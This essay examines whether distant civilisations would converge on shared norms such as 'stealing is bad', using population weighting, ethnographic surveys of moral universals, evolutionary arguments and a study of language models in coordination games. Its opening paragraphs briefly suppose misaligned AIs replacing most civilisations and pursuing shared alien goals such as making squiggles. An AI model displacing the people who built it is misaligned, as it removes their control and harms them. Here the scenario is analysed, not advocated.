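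If misaligned AIs replace many civilisations, the most common value depends on whether the AIs go wrong in the same way. Suppose they replace 90% of civilisations, and the remaining 10% all value well-being. If the AIs' goals are spread evenly over 10,000 objects, each object is valued by only 0.009% of the population, and well-being is still the most common value. If the AIs all share one goal, that goal is the most common, held by 90% of the population.

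Bostrom says we understand alignment failures too poorly to rule out that nearly all of them, in every civilisation, lead towards the same goal. If they do, and the resulting AIs make up most of the cosmic host, the host might prefer our attempt at alignment to fail, because failure would produce another AI that shares its goal. If failures instead produce several competing goals that each require endless resources, the host may prefer us to succeed. Bostrom also questions whether civilisations like ours are typical, since the AIs they build might end up with unusual values. This possibility weakens Dai's premise, but Dai's assumption that we are ordinary seems the more natural starting point.

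Dai's suggestion is a serious problem for the claim that many civilisations value well-being, but a smaller one for the claim that they could identify "stealing is bad", one of Critch's norms, as the expected answer. A machine that wants to make squiggles still needs to keep its metal, so it can follow the argument against stealing as easily as anyone else. Dai's suggestion does make it harder to assume that these civilisations would care about the answer.

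### If expansionists hold most of the resources

Weighting by resources favours civilisations that spread quickly and last a long time. If two civilisations expand in all directions for the same length of time, one at half the speed of the other, the slower one fills an eighth of the volume that the faster one does. Expansionists can dominate even if they are rare. Suppose one civilisation in a thousand spreads to a million stars, while the other 999 keep one star each. The expansionist then controls about 99.9% of the occupied stars.

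Some values may suit expansion better than others. A civilisation that wants to fill space with whatever it loves has a reason to settle every star it reaches. One that fears causing suffering has a reason to stop and check what its colonies will do, and others may claim the territory while it checks. If so, concern about suffering could be common among civilisations but count for little when civilisations are weighted by the resources they control.

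Critch accepts that civilisations with aggressive norms might expand through conquest and come to dominate the cosmic population. He replies, as he does about stealing from outsiders, that the norm reappears at the next larger scale, here as a rule against conquest among the members of a "meta-civilisation".

This reply works best when expansionists meet equally powerful civilisations. Both could lose heavily in a war, whereas a settled border lets each keep growing elsewhere. A civilisation that foresaw many such meetings might plan for coexistence from the start. But the reply is weaker for a conqueror that absorbs everything within reach, because no larger system is left for its conduct to damage.

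Violent civilisations may also tend to destroy themselves once they have sufficiently powerful weapons. This would protect Critch's conclusion only if hardly any survived. If one in a thousand survived and spread across a million stars, it would still outweigh a large number of peaceful civilisations that did not spread.

Expansion doesn't have to involve conquest, though. A civilisation that settles empty space takes nothing from anyone, and it may oppose invasion as strongly as one that never leaves its planet. Weighting by resources is therefore more likely to change which ends are most common than to make conquest focally good. It is also uncertain whether aliens would want to expand at all. *What can we say about the cosmic host* argues that Bostrom's picture relies on assumptions about expansionary motives that need better support.

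### Bacteria and planet-eaters

Critch favours norms that help civilisations survive, grow and reproduce. One commenter on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* suspected that this standard really meant success at being a civilisation like ours. A civilisation that robs outsiders might instead judge success by resemblance to itself. If the standard was command of resources, the commenter thought Critch gave too little weight to bacteria and to singletons (single agents with no rivals) "that have eaten their planet of origin".

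Bacteria have survived, grown and reproduced, but there is good reason to leave them out, because they can't understand a question or form expectations about anyone's answer. This reason has nothing to do with success, so we are first choosing the beings that can take part and only then asking which of them have done well. Critch uses bacteria as evidence that living things need boundaries, which doesn't require counting their values.

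A singleton is harder to exclude, because it may reason better than anyone else. Critch treats civilisations without internal divisions as an edge case in his argument about stealing. They may well be rare, but if we weight civilisations by their stars, one of them could hold most of the votes, as the growth civilisation did. The best reply is probably that a very large singleton will have internal divisions. If signals take years to travel between its stars, its distant parts have to act separately and need to know which resources each will use. Such a singleton could understand why taking things unexpectedly causes trouble. One that stayed on its home planet would have less need for a rule against stealing.

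The same commenter doubted that civilisations we would recognise as such generally look for arrangements that benefit everyone. Many may just try one custom after another and keep the first that works well enough. If so, we could learn less about their norms from Critch's argument from usefulness.

### Letting the population choose itself

To avoid imposing our own weights, Critch proposes letting the members of the population choose them. We start with a distribution D over possible minds that we consider cosmically general. Each kind of being in D has its own idea of which distribution is general. We average these distributions, weighting them by D, to get a new distribution D′. We then repeat the process with D′ and see whether the results converge.

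Suppose there are two types of being. The first thinks a fair population gives the first type a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2. The second type would give them 0.4 and 0.6. If w is the first type's current weight, its next weight is

w′ = 0.8w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4 + 0.4w.

Starting from 0.5 and 0.5, the weights move to 0.6 and 0.4, then to 0.64 and 0.36, then to 0.656 and 0.344. They approach two thirds and one third, where another round changes nothing. Each round cuts the distance to those final weights by 60%, so any other start leads to them too. If the first type starts at 0.9, for example, its weight falls to 0.76 and then 0.704. The procedure is attractive because people who begin with different guesses about the population can end up with the same one.

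The procedure doesn't always work this well. Let a be the weight that the first type gives itself, and b the weight that the second type gives the first. If the weights settle at the same point wherever they start, the first type's final weight is b/(1 − a + b). The table shows what happens when the first type starts with a weight of 0.3 and the second with 0.7.

| a | b | First type's weight after many rounds |
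|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | Two thirds |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | One half |
| 1 | 0.4 | Practically everything |
| 1 | 0 | Still 0.3 |
| 0 | 1 | Alternates between 0.7 and 0.3 |

When each type counts only itself (a = 1, b = 0), the types reach no compromise. Each keeps its starting weight, so the result depends entirely on the original guess. When each type counts only the other, they swap weights for ever.

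The first three rows show a different problem: the procedure rewards self-importance. The first type gets half the final weight if it gives itself 0.6, two thirds if it gives itself 0.8, and nearly all of it if it counts only itself while the second type gives it some weight. A reader of Critch's essay called this danger a "solipsistic attractor", and thought some agents might adopt a narrow view because thinking hard about which other agents exist can be risky. Even slight generosity towards such agents causes the problem. If the first type counts only itself and the second gives it a weight of just 0.01, the second loses 1% of its remaining weight each round, and about half of its original weight after 69 rounds.

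Critch replied by asking whether solipsism would help civilisations at every scale. He thinks they do better when their members recognise that others exist and do useful things they won't do themselves. This is a good reason to expect few solipsists within a successful civilisation, but the procedure doesn't need many, and a singleton has no fellow members to recognise. The others could protect themselves by giving solipsists no weight, but they would then be choosing the population themselves, which the procedure was meant to avoid.

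Critch thinks it more than 50% likely that, if you choose D honestly and don't tailor it to the question, "stealing is bad" will be the focal verdict in D, D′ and every later distribution. He doesn't claim that averaging will settle every question. His estimate is plausible because averaging changes only the weights of the different types, and no set of weights can reverse a verdict that every type shares. The procedure matters when types disagree, and it can then favour the type with the highest opinion of itself. It also treats the population as something we can average. According to *What can we say about the cosmic host*, Bostrom likewise assumes that powerful civilisations' preferences overlap enough for this.

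### Grass and other weak parties

Any weighting by power gives weak beings very little influence. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* observed that a powerless being will gladly cooperate to avoid being crushed, whereas an all-powerful being that knows its position probably has no interest in cooperating. Between these extremes, interest in cooperation seems to fall as power rises. But powerful beings may be unsure where they rank, and some may punish wrongdoing out of pride or honour even when doing so harms them. The commenter saw no reason why these factors should exactly cancel out the advantage of power, and was inclined to give the powerful extra weight, though somewhat less than in proportion to their power. This may help weak beings only slightly. If weight were proportional to power raised to the exponent 0.9, a civilisation with a million times our power would still get about 250,000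 times our weight.

Raemon's doubts about norms between very unequal powers came from thinking about how he treats other kinds of life. He considered present-day language models, grass, redwoods, ants, chimpanzees, pigs and cats. He found it fairly convincing that one should respect the boundaries of beings somewhat more or less capable of agency than oneself, but he wanted a stronger reason to extend this to grass. He also suspected that a being must be able to model the acausal economy to have a place in it. If so, grass would get no weight under any scheme based on cooperation or correlation.

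Critch insisted that a tiny moral weight differs from none, partly because the quantities may become very large. He recommended saying that grass has "almost" no moral value, and Raemon found this reasonably compelling.

Another reader objected that any positive value will eventually add up. If a blade of grass is worth a billionth of a person, then more than a billion blades are worth more than a person. Critch asked why each additional blade couldn't be worth less than the one before. For example, if each blade is worth 0.999 times as much as the previous one, the total never exceeds 1,000 times the value of the first blade, or a millionth of a person, however many blades there are.

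The reader answered that philosophers had already tried this approach on the Repugnant Conclusion, which says that a huge number of lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller number of excellent ones, and that it had failed. The approach has an awkward consequence: the value of a lawn here depends on how much grass there is elsewhere. Humans have reason to worry about this too, because if a great power valued civilisations the same way and a vast number already existed, one more like ours would be worth almost nothing to it.

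*Morality as coordination vs altruism* distinguishes acts that are bad because they make coordination harder from acts people consider bad out of empathy or on principle, and notes that people often confuse the two. Critch's argument against stealing is mainly about coordination, so it best protects beings whose cooperation others need. A civilisation that could flatten Earth as easily as we mow a lawn would need another reason to spare it, such as concern for the people living here.

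## How far do human societies share values?

The populations compared so far were imagined, but human societies, which range from bands of hunters to industrial states, are the only civilisations we can observe. If they disagreed about whether stealing is bad, it would be hard to believe that civilisations on other planets agree. It is less clear what we could conclude from agreement among human societies, because they are all related to one another.

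### Many societies, one species

In the 1880s, the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs among some 350 peoples. The statistician Francis Galton, who was in the audience, asked how many of these cases were independent. Neighbours copy each other, and peoples with common ancestors inherit their customs, so ten societies with the same custom might represent a single invention. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem.

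A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much it can matter. If n societies have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they tell us as much about an average as the following number of independent societies:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between societies is only 0.1, 60 societies provide about as much evidence as 8.7 independent ones, and 256 provide about as much as 9.7. Adding more societies can never bring this number to 10.

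Contact between societies can also make a view that began with a small lead look like a universal truth. In *The Meta-Wisdom of Crowds*, Sytsma, Muldoon and Nichols simulated 1,000 people who each held or rejected a belief and repeatedly sampled one another's opinions. Those who thought there was a single right answer switched sides when they saw a clear majority against them. When everyone started out thinking this, the population soon became unanimous unless opinion was almost evenly split at first. When no one did, it became unanimous only if one side started well ahead. Societies that trade and send out missionaries might converge similarly, and their agreement would then reflect whichever view was more common when they met.

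Researchers can reduce the effects of contact and descent by choosing societies that are far apart, but all humans still share the same biology. Suppose one theory is that every civilisation needs a norm against stealing, and another is that the norm comes from a quirk of the primate brain. Under either theory, we would expect to find the norm in every human society, so finding it everywhere doesn't favour either one. Human evidence is therefore better for refuting claims about civilisations in general than for confirming them.

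### Seven kinds of cooperation

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested a theory they call morality-as-cooperation, according to which morals are solutions to problems that recur wherever people can gain by working together. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, reciprocating (both returning favours and taking revenge), being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property. Bravery and respect for superiors are on the list because rivals can settle a dispute without a damaging fight if they display their strength and the weaker one gives way.

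Curry and colleagues took their evidence from the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of anthropologists' descriptions of societies. They used a sample of 60 societies from six regions, which the archive had drawn up partly to reduce Galton's problem. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of reliable material, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year. Curry and colleagues collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms, and two of the researchers judged whether each paragraph presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third coder, who didn't know the hypothesis, then judged the 1,426 paragraphs the first two had marked relevant.

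The final set contained 962 moral judgements, of which 961 were positive. The exception concerned the Chuuk of Micronesia, who, according to one ethnographer, admire open theft because it shows that the thief isn't afraid of others. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk present respect for property as good.

| Behaviour | Paragraphs calling it good | Societies with such a paragraph, out of 60 | Share of societies that could disagree |
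|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 214 | 47 | 6% |
| Helping one's group | 127 | 44 | 7% |
| Reciprocating | 151 | 43 | 7% |
| Being brave | 101 | 32 | 9% |
| Respecting superiors | 133 | 35 | 8% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 17 | 9 | 28% |
| Respecting property | 218 | 54 | 5% |

The coders agreed only moderately at first. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.58 overall, 0.75 for property and 0.14 for dividing resources, where the third coder had counted sharing of any kind. They then discussed their differences until they agreed. They had disagreed only about whether a paragraph was relevant, never about whether it was positive or negative, so the near-unanimous result doesn't depend on how they resolved their differences.

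However, the instructions made positive results easier to get. Merely mentioning "property rights" or "family loyalty" counted as approval, so an ethnographer who used such a phrase in passing would have added to the positive total. Probably no equally casual phrase added to the negative total.

### What a missing counterexample shows

No society in the sample treated any of the seven behaviours as bad on balance. This rules out the view that societies pick their morals more or less at random, but some societies outside the sample could still disagree. If a share s of all societies held the opposite view, n independent societies would include none of them with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. The last column of the table gives the value of s at which this probability falls to 5%. For property, with evidence from 54 societies, s is about 5%. For dividing disputed resources, with evidence from only nine,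 more than a quarter of all societies could disagree and there would still be a 1 in 20 chance that none of them appeared in the sample. Since the societies aren't fully independent, the true limits are higher.

The calculation also assumes that ethnographers would have recorded a contrary judgement if they had met one. Curry and colleagues point out that nobody wrote these descriptions to test their theory. They found more of the seven values in societies with more paragraphs in the archive, and concluded that the values are probably more widespread than their figures suggest. This is reasonable, but a short record can leave out disapproval of these values as easily as approval. Still, a people who thought it wrong to help a brother would have astonished most visitors, who would surely have written it down but might not have mentioned a people who merely didn't care.

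The psychologist Paul Bloom, in a comment published with the paper, asked what would count as evidence against the theory. This is a good question because Curry and colleagues allow that people may condemn a cooperative act when it gets in the way of a larger form of cooperation, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. They explain the Chuuk case similarly, saying that respect for property gave way to admiration for dominance. With seven values to choose from, a defender of the theory can usually explain a counterexample by saying that one value outranked the others.

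Bloom also objected that morality covers more than cooperation. People everywhere care about how others treat the dead, and a villager who is outraged to catch a man having sex with a pig is not objecting to a failure to cooperate. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban added that norms can be harmful, such as bans on kidney sales that would benefit both buyer and seller. Curry and colleagues replied that strategies for cooperation can misfire, especially in new situations, and that much of sexual morality may turn out to be about cooperation between partners.

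These objections count more against the theory of what morality is than against the finding that seven norms recur. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, a review article, criticises morality-as-cooperation for neglecting disgust and purity. A rival account, moral foundations theory, includes purity among its five proposed universal concerns, along with care, fairness, loyalty and authority (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024, *Decoding morality across cultures*). Even if all human societies care about purity, their ideas of it often concern food, sex and disease, so those ideas are among the least likely to mean anything to beings with different bodies.

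Researchers may also find only the norms they look for. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* starts from traditional lists of acts believed to bring divine punishment, rather than from existing theories, because of doubts that those theories capture the full range of moral concerns outside the West. If such lists contain norms that no Western theory predicts, a survey of seven predicted norms can show that those seven are common, but not that they are the most common.

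### Reading 256 societies by machine

Hand-coding is slow, so Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used a computer to extend the survey to 256 societies, including the original 60. They compiled lists of words associated with each of the seven values and their opposites, such as "birthright" for property and "cowardly" for a lack of heroism. A program then counted how many words from each list appeared in 9,653 paragraphs about ethics. The frequencies differed only slightly between regions and between ways of making a living, such as herding and farming.

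Word counts are a crude guide to what a paragraph is about. Alfano and colleagues checked the method against the earlier hand-coding and found that it was right about 80% of the time. But few paragraphs concern any particular value, so most of the paragraphs it flagged were mistakes. For family values, it flagged 579 paragraphs, only 110 of which were among the 138 that human coders had identified. It also estimated that 58% of the original 60 societies valued fair division, compared with 15% in the hand-coding.

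Alfano and colleagues argue that the program probably makes similar errors everywhere. Paragraphs from the 196 new societies used moral words about as often as those from the original 60, so the researchers infer that the seven values are about as common in both groups. This inference is sensible, but the method can't distinguish praise from blame. "Helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" get the same score. The study therefore shows that people in many more societies talk about these matters, but it relies on the earlier study for the claim that they approve.

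It is more informative where the researchers read the paragraphs themselves. One ethnographer of the !Kung of southern Africa reported that they attach no value to fighting and that their heroes are healers. Another wrote that the Navajo feel no moral obligation to return a favour, although a different ethnographer wrote that they are unwilling to accept one without repaying it. Because accounts of the same people can conflict, a single counterexample or confirmation is less reliable. Malik, Youk and colleagues (2025) have since built a better dictionary from crowdsourced judgements, but they tested it on texts such as news reports and presidential speeches, so it hasn't yet changed the findings across societies.

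### The same order in different strengths

Two societies can approve of the same things and still make opposite choices if they rank them differently. Ethnographies rarely show these rankings, because a paragraph usually records that people value something but not how much. Questionnaires measure this better. In 2001, the psychologists Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared how people rated a list of values as guiding principles in their lives. They used representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, and samples of schoolteachers from 56 nations and students from 54.

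The average rankings of values were surprisingly similar across samples. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism usually ranked highest, and power, tradition and stimulation lowest, with security, conformity, achievement and pleasure in between. In 83% of the samples, the ranking correlated with the overall one at 0.8 or higher, where 1 is a perfect match. Schwartz and Bardi suggested that every society needs its members to care for those close to them and to do useful work willingly, so it encourages values that lead them to behave this way.

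This is some of the best evidence that humans share priorities as well as norms. But teachers and students across societies have more in common than farmers or herders do, since nearly all of them attended modern schools. People may also report the values they think they should have, and few would tell a researcher that power over others is their guiding principle, even if it is.

In the Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, visitors to a website chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The researchers collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Overall, people strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

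The strength of these preferences varied a good deal. Countries fell into three broad clusters, labelled Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which included Japan and China, than in the Southern one, which included much of Latin America. People in countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally. The visitors were volunteers, many of them young men, so the figures may not represent whole countries. Still, a general principle such as "save more lives" would be a safer guess about an unfamiliar country's values than any particular trade-off between a child and a pensioner.

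### Paying people to match

Critch's Schelling question asks people to predict one another's answers, which none of these studies did. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) introduced a method that comes much closer to Critch's question. Participants read about a situation and rate how socially appropriate each possible action would be. They win money if their rating matches the others' most common rating, so they have a reason to report the group's view even if they disagree with it.

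Krupka and Weber applied this to the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide some money and the other has no say. In one version, the dictator starts with $10 and can give some away. In another, each player starts with $5, and the dictator can give or take. The dictator can end up with all $10 in either version, but people rate this as less appropriate when it involves taking the other player's $5.

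To predict behaviour, they combined the ratings with the money at stake. In simplified form, the value of an action to a dictator is

U = m + γN,

where m is the money she keeps, N is how appropriate others consider the action, and γ is how much she cares about that. Suppose an equal split has a rating of 0.9, while keeping everything has −0.6 in the giving version and −0.9 in the taking version. In the giving version, she keeps everything if 10 − 0.6γ is more than 5 + 0.9γ, which is true when γ is below about 3.3. In the taking version, the threshold falls to about 2.8. Someone whose γ is 3 will therefore keep all the money in one version and share it equally in the other. (These ratings are invented to show how the model works.)

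The elicited norms, together with concern for money, accounted for changes in sharing across several versions of the game, including earlier experiments by other researchers. Most theories of generosity couldn't explain these changes. People also gave norms a fairly constant weight relative to money, so Krupka and Weber could use one experiment to predict the effects of changes in another. People who can name the expected answer thus tend to give it some weight in what they do, but a dictator who cares enough about money will keep it even when they know what others think.

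The matching task may also make people's answers less self-serving. Smith and Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. The player who had done more thought it fair to divide the reward in proportion to work, while the other thought equal shares were fair. But when Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton used Krupka and Weber's method in *Identifying social norms using coordination games* (2015), dictators, recipients and bystanders reported much the same norms. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different games, but it suggests that people with opposed interests can agree on which answer is expected, even where they would disagree about which is right. Critch's argument depends on this kind of agreement.

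All these people could picture the group they were trying to match. In *When in Rome*, Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022) varied that group. They asked participants born inside and outside the United States about tipping and punctuality, where norms are known to differ between countries. Some had to match a random participant from their university, and others someone from a particular birthplace. A person who knows both sets of customs might sensibly give two different answers, just as the Parisian should go to the tower to meet a tourist and to the cathedral to meet a neighbour.

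A closer test of Critch's claim would hide the partner's origin. If people from many countries had to match answers with a partner who might come from anywhere, they couldn't use local rules about tipping. They would have to rely on judgements they expected everyone to know, though they would still be picturing other humans.

### Where the agreement stops

Human societies seem to agree most about norms stated in general terms. When ethnographers describe particular cases, they find differences in whom a norm protects, what it covers and what outranks it.

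Respect for property is the clearest example. Curry and colleagues found it in more societies than any of the other values, but societies varied considerably in who could own what. Men, women, children and chiefs had different rights, and in some places people could own other people. A slave-owner and an abolitionist might both say that stealing is bad, while the slave-owner accused the abolitionist of theft for helping a slave escape. The same difficulty arose with the disputed field, where both sides endorsed the norm but disagreed about who had broken it.

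Societies also rank the same duties differently. The philosopher David Wong, in his comment on the paper, cited a disagreement between two Confucians. Confucius praised a son who did not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi held that a son should do what is right even when his father wishes otherwise. The most common conflict Curry and colleagues found in the ethnographies was between helping family and helping the group, and their impression was that some societies put family first and others the group. Societies sometimes agree more about serious wrongs. An older study listed in Curry and colleagues' supplement found a general consensus across India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia on how much punishment various antisocial acts deserved.

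The differences that matter most for civilisations that never meet are in how societies treat outsiders. The instructions for coding respect for property qualify the example of not stealing with "from your group at least". A society that forbade theft within the group but celebrated stealing from outsiders would therefore have counted as confirming the norm. Alfano and colleagues found several societies that come close to this. According to one account, the Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle. On the island of Wogeo, near New Guinea, relatives treated it as a good joke when their boys robbed another village's gardens.

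Other evidence suggests that moral concern weakens with distance. In surveys that Curry and colleagues collected, loyalty to the local community was at least moderate in 77 of 83 societies, but loyalty to the wider society reached that level in only 60 of 84. In *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) found that people tended to judge a wrong less harshly if it had happened long ago or far away. Another civilisation would be farther away than any society on Earth. Curry and colleagues predict that people will regard some harm between competing groups as morally neutral, because a norm that exists to support cooperation has little function where there is none.

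These exemptions refute the claim that every society condemns stealing, whoever the victim is, but not the weaker claim that every society condemns some stealing. They also don't settle Critch's version of universality, which is about the answer people would expect from strangers. A Bedouin raider who was proud of his stolen cattle could still have guessed that most of the world's herders would condemn cattle thieves, as he would if someone stole his own cattle.

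Admiration for a theft doesn't always mean approval of it. Among the Sarakatsani, shepherds in Greece, even the victims of a successful animal thief admired him, because the theft took courage and skill. The ethnographer added that the thief's bravery didn't make the act legal. If nobody had minded losing animals or tried to guard them, there would have been little to admire. The Pashtun of northern Pakistan are a harder case, since one ethnographer reported that they encouraged children to steal from other houses and from each other, as a sign of self-reliance. This happened within the community, so a distinction between insiders and outsiders can't explain it.

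Critch's definition of stealing might exclude some of these cases, because it covers only taking that upsets people's expectations about who controls what. If two tribes have raided each other every spring for generations, both expect the raids and plan for them, so the raids may not count as stealing. But the more raids we exclude, the less the norm against stealing protects anyone who lives beside a raider.

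Critch's other reply, that groups belong to larger systems which theft also damages, has some support in human history. Neighbouring peoples who once raided each other have often come to share laws, and people now condemn many thefts that their ancestors would have celebrated. But these changes followed long contact, and trade, conquest and courts helped bring them about. Human history is therefore good evidence that societies develop norms against stealing among their own members, but much weaker evidence that they extend those norms, unprompted, to strangers they will never meet.

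## What do evolution and AI systems suggest about other minds?

All human societies descend from the same social apes, so their agreement on values may only show what those apes needed. Bees and octopuses evolved along different lines from humans, and engineers produce language models by a process quite unlike evolution. None has founded a civilisation, but they give some idea of how far a mind's morals depend on its origin.

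### A bee's sense of duty

In *The Descent of Man*, Charles Darwin argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was about as developed as ours. Social animals enjoy company, feel some sympathy for their companions and help them. An intelligent one also remembers what it has done. Hunger passes and is hard to recall vividly, but the social instinct lasts, so an animal that has snatched a companion's food will later feel dissatisfied with what it did. Once the animals can talk, each learns what the others expect of it, and habit strengthens its willingness to comply.

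Darwin thought that consciences could demand different things. If people grew up exactly as hive-bees do, he wrote in the second edition of *The Descent of Man* (1874), unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would surely look for a milder way to limit the population. Darwin doubted this, because many human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing infant girls. The writer Frances Power Cobbe complained that his example reversed social duty, and he answered that the bees' instincts had evolved for the good of their community.

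Darwin expected other intelligent social species to have a conscience, but not necessarily ours. This challenges Critch's expectation that strangers would call killing bad, although an intelligent bee might agree that killing is bad in general and make an exception for surplus brothers. Darwin also observed that social animals extend their sympathy only to their own group, not to their whole species. Real honeybees defend their own honey and will rob weaker colonies of theirs.

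The philosopher Michael Ruse took up the question in "Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?", an essay in the collection *Extraterrestrials* (1985). That year, he and the biologist Edward O. Wilson called ethics "an illusion put in place by natural selection" to make us cooperate. If they are right, a species with different needs could have a different illusion. In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (1986), they rejected the idea that moral premises, like mathematical truths, hold regardless of our evolutionary history. They thought it easy to imagine intelligent aliens who sincerely held moral rules we would find repugnant, such as rules favouring cannibalism.

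*Xenology*, a survey of ideas about extraterrestrial life, gives further examples. A species that bears too many females might approve of infanticide, and one that has to eat its own kind to survive might consider killing deeply moral. Intelligent but solitary creatures, such as clever octopuses, might have no notion of truthfulness or reciprocity because they would rarely have had to deal with each other.

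Other writers accept that morality evolved but think alien morality may resemble ours. Richards (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics*, agrees with Darwin that our moral system comes from an evolved capacity, but argues that aliens could not have a radically different system. *Terrestrial and extraterrestrial altruism* suggests that we might ask aliens whether one should tell the truth, keep promises and be just, instead of asking them about the value of pi. It raises the possibility that the Golden Rule, to treat others as we would like them to treat us, is as universally true as the theory of relativity.

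Octopuses are the easiest of these cases to answer, because creatures that never cooperate are unlikely to build a civilisation. Most of the minds we are asking about will therefore have had to live together somehow. This argument doesn't answer the case of bees, which cooperate better than we do.

### What selection would do elsewhere

In *Darwin's Aliens* (2017), Levin and colleagues argued that natural selection should operate on other planets too, because it is the only known process that can produce living things that look designed when there is no designer. On Earth, life became more complex through major transitions, in which units that once reproduced separately came to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole, as cells did when they formed animals. Such a transition requires some way of aligning the parts' interests, or competition between them will break up the whole. Levin and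 colleagues therefore expected complex aliens to consist of parts within parts, with mechanisms at each level that limit conflict.

This supports Critch's claim that norms which limit conflict can be useful at several scales. However, biologists count the honeybee colony as one of these transitions, and the same evolutionary process produced both the workers' devotion to the hive and their attacks on their brothers. A common process can therefore produce cooperation without producing a common set of rules.

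Reciprocity gives a stronger reason to expect some of the same rules, because it doesn't require the parties to be relatives or parts of one body. Suppose two creatures meet repeatedly. At each meeting, each can pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, where b is greater than c. After every meeting, there is a probability w that they will meet again, so they can expect 1/(1 − w) meetings in all. A reciprocator helps the first time and then copies what the other did last, a strategy known as tit for tat. Two reciprocators help each other every time and can each expect (b − c)/(1 − w). A creature that never helps gets b from a reciprocator once and nothing afterwards. Against a reciprocator, it is therefore better to reciprocate than never to help when

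(b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b.

If a helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 3, reciprocity can be stable only if the two have more than a one in three chance of meeting again. Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton published an analysis of this kind in 1981, after tit for tat had won Axelrod's two computer tournaments. This condition doesn't depend on anything specific to primates or Earth, so reciprocity is a good candidate for a value that many civilisations would reach independently.

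Reciprocity also has to get started, and a single reciprocator among creatures that never help will only lose by it. If everyone either reciprocates or never helps, and they meet at random, reciprocators do better when their share of the population is greater than

c(1 − w) / (w(b − c)).

With the same costs and benefits, and a 90% chance of meeting again, reciprocators must make up about 6% of the population to spread. If the chance falls to 50%, they must make up half. A species could therefore remain stuck without reciprocity even though all its members would gain from it.

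Reciprocity can break down later as well. If one of two tit-for-tat players fails to help by mistake, the other retaliates, and they can go on punishing each other in turn. A more forgiving player avoids this, but partners may exploit one that forgives too often. With these costs and benefits, and partners who are almost certain to meet again, a player can safely forgive at most about two offences in three. In a large group, a reciprocator can't withdraw help from one shirker without withdrawing it from everyone else. A party strong enough to take what it wants has little reason to wait for favours.

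Direct reciprocity gives civilisations no reason to help each other if they never meet, because w is then 0 and c/b is always above zero. Direct reciprocity could still explain why most civilisations know what a broken promise is and disapprove of one among neighbours. They would need some other reason, such as evidential cooperation or a habit of treating everyone alike, to extend the norm against breaking promises to strangers they will never meet.

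### Language models try to match

Language models, unlike humans, have no childhood, body or evolutionary past. In a study first released in January 2026, Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models the questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three random orders. The models were again told to pick, guess or coordinate, but the partner was now another language model.

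The scores below are averages of the coordination index multiplied by the number of options, so a score of 1 is no better than chance. With five options, perfect agreement would score 5.

| City and instruction | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

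The models matched or beat people in most of these comparisons, but each column pools answers from closely related models. When Aharon and colleagues mixed models from three families, the mixture was still competitive with people in Amsterdam but did clearly worse in Nottingham.

The models also gained much less than people did from trying to coordinate. People's scores rose by 0.73 in Amsterdam and 0.98 in Nottingham when they went from picking to coordinating, while neither family of models gained more than 0.29. Most of the models' agreement was therefore already there when they had no partner to think about, so by Mehta and colleagues' test it came mostly from shared taste.

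The models' mistakes fit this reading. When asked to choose among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people favoured 2000, but models often chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. Most people who were trying to match chose "win money" from a list of prizes, while models most often chose "win chocolate". Extra reasoning didn't reliably help. One model often wrote a long rationale and then chose the first option, even though the options were listed in random order.

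A hint about culture helped more. On a question about times of the week, people from Nottingham mostly chose Saturday night. When the prompt included the information that the models and their partners came from Nottingham, the models also chose Saturday night almost every time and scored 4.74. Their training had evidently given them enough information about people to produce this answer, but they did not do so reliably without the hint.

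Aharon and colleagues also pooled human answers with those of a single model, GPT-oss-120B. The pool scored about 1.3, which was 0.87 lower than people alone in Nottingham. If half the pool's answers were human, a quarter of all pairs were two people, who score about 2.2, and a quarter were two model answers, which can hardly average below 1. The other half paired a person with the model and can then have averaged only about 1.0, which means people and the model matched each other about as often as if they had chosen at random. This is a rough estimate from small samples, but it resembles the case of the visitor and the Parisian, who each coordinate well with people like themselves but not with each other.

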